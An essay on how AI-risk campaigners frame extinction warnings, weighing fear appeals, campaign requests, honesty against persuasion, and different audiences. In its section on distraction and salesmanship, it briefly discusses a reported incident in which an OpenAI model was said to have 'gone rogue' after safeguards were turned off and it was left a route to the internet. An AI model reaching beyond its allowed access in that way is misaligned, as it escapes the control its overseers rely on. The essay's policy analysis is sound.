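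The forum post claims that concern about one danger can produce protection against a very different one, though it concedes that this is the least proven of its claims. It gives two historical examples. Public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped to produce the Online Safety Act, which ministers have since extended to AI chatbots. A campaign for a privacy law in California led about twenty states to pass similar laws. Neither example shows protection spreading to a very different danger, because the British law still deals with online harm and the state laws with privacy.

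An experiment could help settle whether messages about children and chatbots build support for a treaty on superintelligence. Researchers could show one group such a message and another group nothing, then ask both about the treaty a month later. If the first group were no more supportive, campaigners would know they had to make the case for the treaty separately.

### Join the threat to a request

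PauseAI, ControlAI and the organisers of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence all talk about extinction, but each then gives people something to do.

| Campaign | What it wants from governments | What it asks of ordinary people |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A moratorium on the most advanced AI | March, join a local group, write to politicians |
| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | Write to their own representative |
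| Statement on Superintelligence | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Sign |

Research on fear appeals favours this approach in principle, but telling people what to do does not necessarily convince them that it works. Someone who signs the Statement, for example, knows how to sign it but may still doubt that the signature matters.

ControlAI can best answer that doubt because it has results to show. According to the forum post, a team of three persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. UnHerd (2026) reported that, the day before Coxon resigned, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that ControlAI had drafted. A supporter who writes to an MP can therefore see that other MPs have already backed such measures. But politicians risk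 far less by stating their support than by voting to restrict a profitable industry, and bills that MPs introduce without the government's backing rarely become law.

The Statement on Superintelligence asks the least of people. Its proposed ban would end once scientists agreed broadly enough, which may attract people who would reject a permanent ban. But this condition is vague, and a government could not easily tell when it had been met. PauseAI asks for the most effort, and its turnout has grown but remains small.

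The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement suggested no action for the public, but the organization now advises supporters to go beyond describing the threat. Its *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends starting from shared values, speaking plainly and personally, staying grounded in reality and keeping the conversation constructive.

### Give a number and admit the plan is unfinished

Staff at AI companies often state a probability and then describe what their employer is doing about it. Hubinger did this in September, though City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "trying its best" but was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem for superintelligence. He also said that the risk from current models was low, which implies that people still have time.

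In Witte's model, such an admission looks harmful because it makes the remedy seem weaker and the threat no smaller. But Hubinger was talking about a technical plan to make superintelligence safe. Governments and companies could also follow a political plan to slow down until researchers have a technical one, and the lack of a technical plan is a good argument for slowing down.

Suppose a listener trusts the company and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, or 4% if governments slow AI down. After hearing Hubinger, the listener raises the estimate without a slowdown to 30%. If they believe researchers would use the extra time well, they might put the risk with a slowdown at 15%, so slowing down would now reduce the risk by 15 percentage points instead of one. If they conclude that nobody knows what to do with the time, they might put it at 29%, and they have become nearly fatalistic. The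 same honest statement can lead to either result, so a speaker who admits that the technical plan is incomplete should also explain what more time would achieve.

No experiment has tested this with AI. The closest evidence comes from fear appeals that cast doubt on remedies such as condoms, which still had a small positive effect. But those remedies have a record of working, unlike the remedies proposed for AI risk.

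Coxon's account of staff who feel trapped in a race, reported by Euronews (2026), also left unclear what could be done. A reader could infer that governments must step in, or that nobody can stop the race. Forlini complained that Coxon proposed no legislation and gave no documents or specific examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. Employees had been more specific in July, when more than 1,300 signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*.

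Listeners can't check a numerical estimate of the risk. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he reached 10%. The figure is a personal judgement, since there are no past extinctions caused by AI from which to calculate a probability. "More than 10%" is still more informative than "could", but it persuades only people who trust the speaker's judgement.

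### The charges of distraction and salesmanship

Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said, but he objects that fraud, deepfakes, sexual images of children and copyright breaches need laws now. He cites the science policy researcher Jack Stilgoe's worry that talk of extinction may obscure these problems, whether or not anyone intends it to.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that catastrophic warnings distract readers from present harms, though they could still distract legislatures. California's legislature is one counterexample, since it passed the first state law on AI companion chatbots in the same session as SB 53. AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems, makes a more moderate complaint in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It says it takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence gets outsized attention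 while existing models need rules. No experiment can settle whether that attention is outsized, because people would first have to agree on how much each danger deserves.

Ball's point about responsibility is more useful to advocates. News reports said that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", as if no one had been in charge of it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Described that way, the incident was OpenAI's fault, and people can demand that the company change.

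Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the Social Change Lab's trial, and a sense of injustice is associated with taking part in collective action more generally. These are correlations, but they suggest that warnings miss a chance to motivate people when they present AI as a force of nature that no one is responsible for. Advocates can say who is responsible and still warn about extinction, as Coxon did by accusing two companies by name.

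Some critics go further and argue that the industry benefits from the warnings. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette companies, which answered evidence of harm in the 1950s by calling for more research. AI companies, it argues, instead divert attention to possible future risks. *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) similarly calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. Yet it also lists among the early warnings the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which appeared before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Companies may have profited from the story, but they didn't invent it, and MIRI tells it to shut them down.

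Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning of extinction can be sincere and still work as an advertisement, because a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful, and investors pay for power. MacInnes reports in *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’* that Coxon wrote "this is not a marketing stunt", but that denial is about motive and doesn't answer Serazio's point about effect. To test that point, researchers would have to find out whether people who read an extinction warning become keener to buy AI products or shares.

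Whatever its effect on sales, the suspicion gives people a reason to reject the message. About a quarter of Americans in the Politico poll had this suspicion. It applies more to a chief executive with shares to sell than to a researcher who has just given up shares.

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that the public, which funds and fuels the technology, should respond to AI companies' warnings by demanding more than promises of economic growth. People can make that demand whether they think the warnings are true or exaggerated.

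### May a worried speaker choose the milder message?

A campaigner who believes that AI will probably kill everyone, but that talking about jobs wins more support, has to choose between saying what they believe and saying what persuades. Soares reports that people regularly accuse him of dodging this choice by insisting that honesty is also what works. They have a point, since the British trial suggests that honesty may not be what works with the general public.

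Choosing a topic is not dishonest in itself. A doctor who thinks a patient should lose weight to protect their heart may start with the patient's sore knees, which are a real problem too. Choosing a topic becomes deceptive when the campaigner hides a belief that the audience would want to know. A parent who joins a campaign for safer chatbots might feel used if they learned that its leaders really wanted to halt AI development worldwide.

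Trippenbach and colleagues publish their strategy, including the hope that rules prompted by suicides will later help prevent catastrophe. The parents may never read it, but opponents could quote it to argue that the concern for children is a front.

The cost depends on how likely people are to find out. Say a blunt message wins over 200 people in every 1,000 and a mild one wins over 300, but only 50 of the 300 stay if they learn what the speaker left out. The mild message then does better only if the chance of discovery is below 40%:

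300 − (250 × chance of discovery) = 200, so the chance is 0.4

These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much trust an AI campaign loses this way. For well-known advocates, though, the chance of discovery must be close to 100%, because many have written about extinction online for years. A teachers' union that worries about chatbots and has never thought about superintelligence has no such views to hide.

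Silence also does harm even if nobody discovers it, because if worried experts all talk about something milder, the public will reasonably conclude that experts aren't worried. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites an argument that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist, and recommends attention to whether AI researchers feel comfortable saying what they believe. MIRI makes a related argument that candour can bring ideas into acceptable debate.

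Honesty also limits how frightening a message can be. The case for Sobel's bill included the claim that the heads of AI companies put the chance of AI ending all human life at 10% to 25%. When Amodei gave that range in a 2023 interview, he meant the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, which includes disasters that many people would survive. An opponent who notices the difference can use it to dismiss the rest of the case.

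Campaigners often don't have to choose between near-term harms and catastrophe, because they can start with the first and move on to the second, as the script in the Engagious focus groups did. They can also choose their tone separately from their content. Soares says that by courage he means what people say, not how they say it, and he accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash.

### Who is listening?

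MIRI and Trippenbach et al. disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly write for different audiences. MIRI writes mainly for policymakers and their staff, followed by their advisers, the public and technical experts. Trippenbach et al. focus on voters. The forum post praises ControlAI for raising extinction risk with parliamentarians but argues that extinction is the wrong message for building public pressure.

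| Audience | What they can do | What they most need to hear |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Propose and pass laws | A specific measure, and evidence that voters want it |
| Researchers at AI companies | Refuse work, report dangers, resign | Technical arguments, and what colleagues are willing to do |
| Voters | Vote, write, march, persuade others | Why the danger concerns them, and why their effort would count |

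Legislators have the most obvious reason to believe they can act, so in Witte's model they should tolerate a frightening message best. Soares describes a dinner at which other guests cautiously told an elected official that AI might help Iran obtain nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting in three years. This is only one anecdote, and Soares tells it to make a point. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, soon echoed the extinction statement publicly, in a September 2023 speech to the European Parliament.

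Legislators also have to divide limited time between dangers. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that its members had a hard job separating "mundane issues" such as privacy, bias and unemployment from existential risks. The word "mundane" may fairly describe the difference in scale, but a member whose constituents have lost their jobs could easily hear it as contempt.

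Soares's own experience shows that persuading legislators in private is not enough. When he wrote his case for courage in 2025, none of the members of Congress who had privately praised the book would endorse it publicly. They may have feared that voters would think them odd. If so, MIRI's strategy needs the public support that Trippenbach and colleagues want to build, and a politician who already understands the danger could use a campaign about jobs or children as political cover for a stronger law.

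Researchers at AI companies are a small audience with unusual power. Many have already heard the arguments, so learning that people at rival companies would also stop may influence them more than a more frightening message. The July letter helped in that respect by letting its signatories see that they were not alone.
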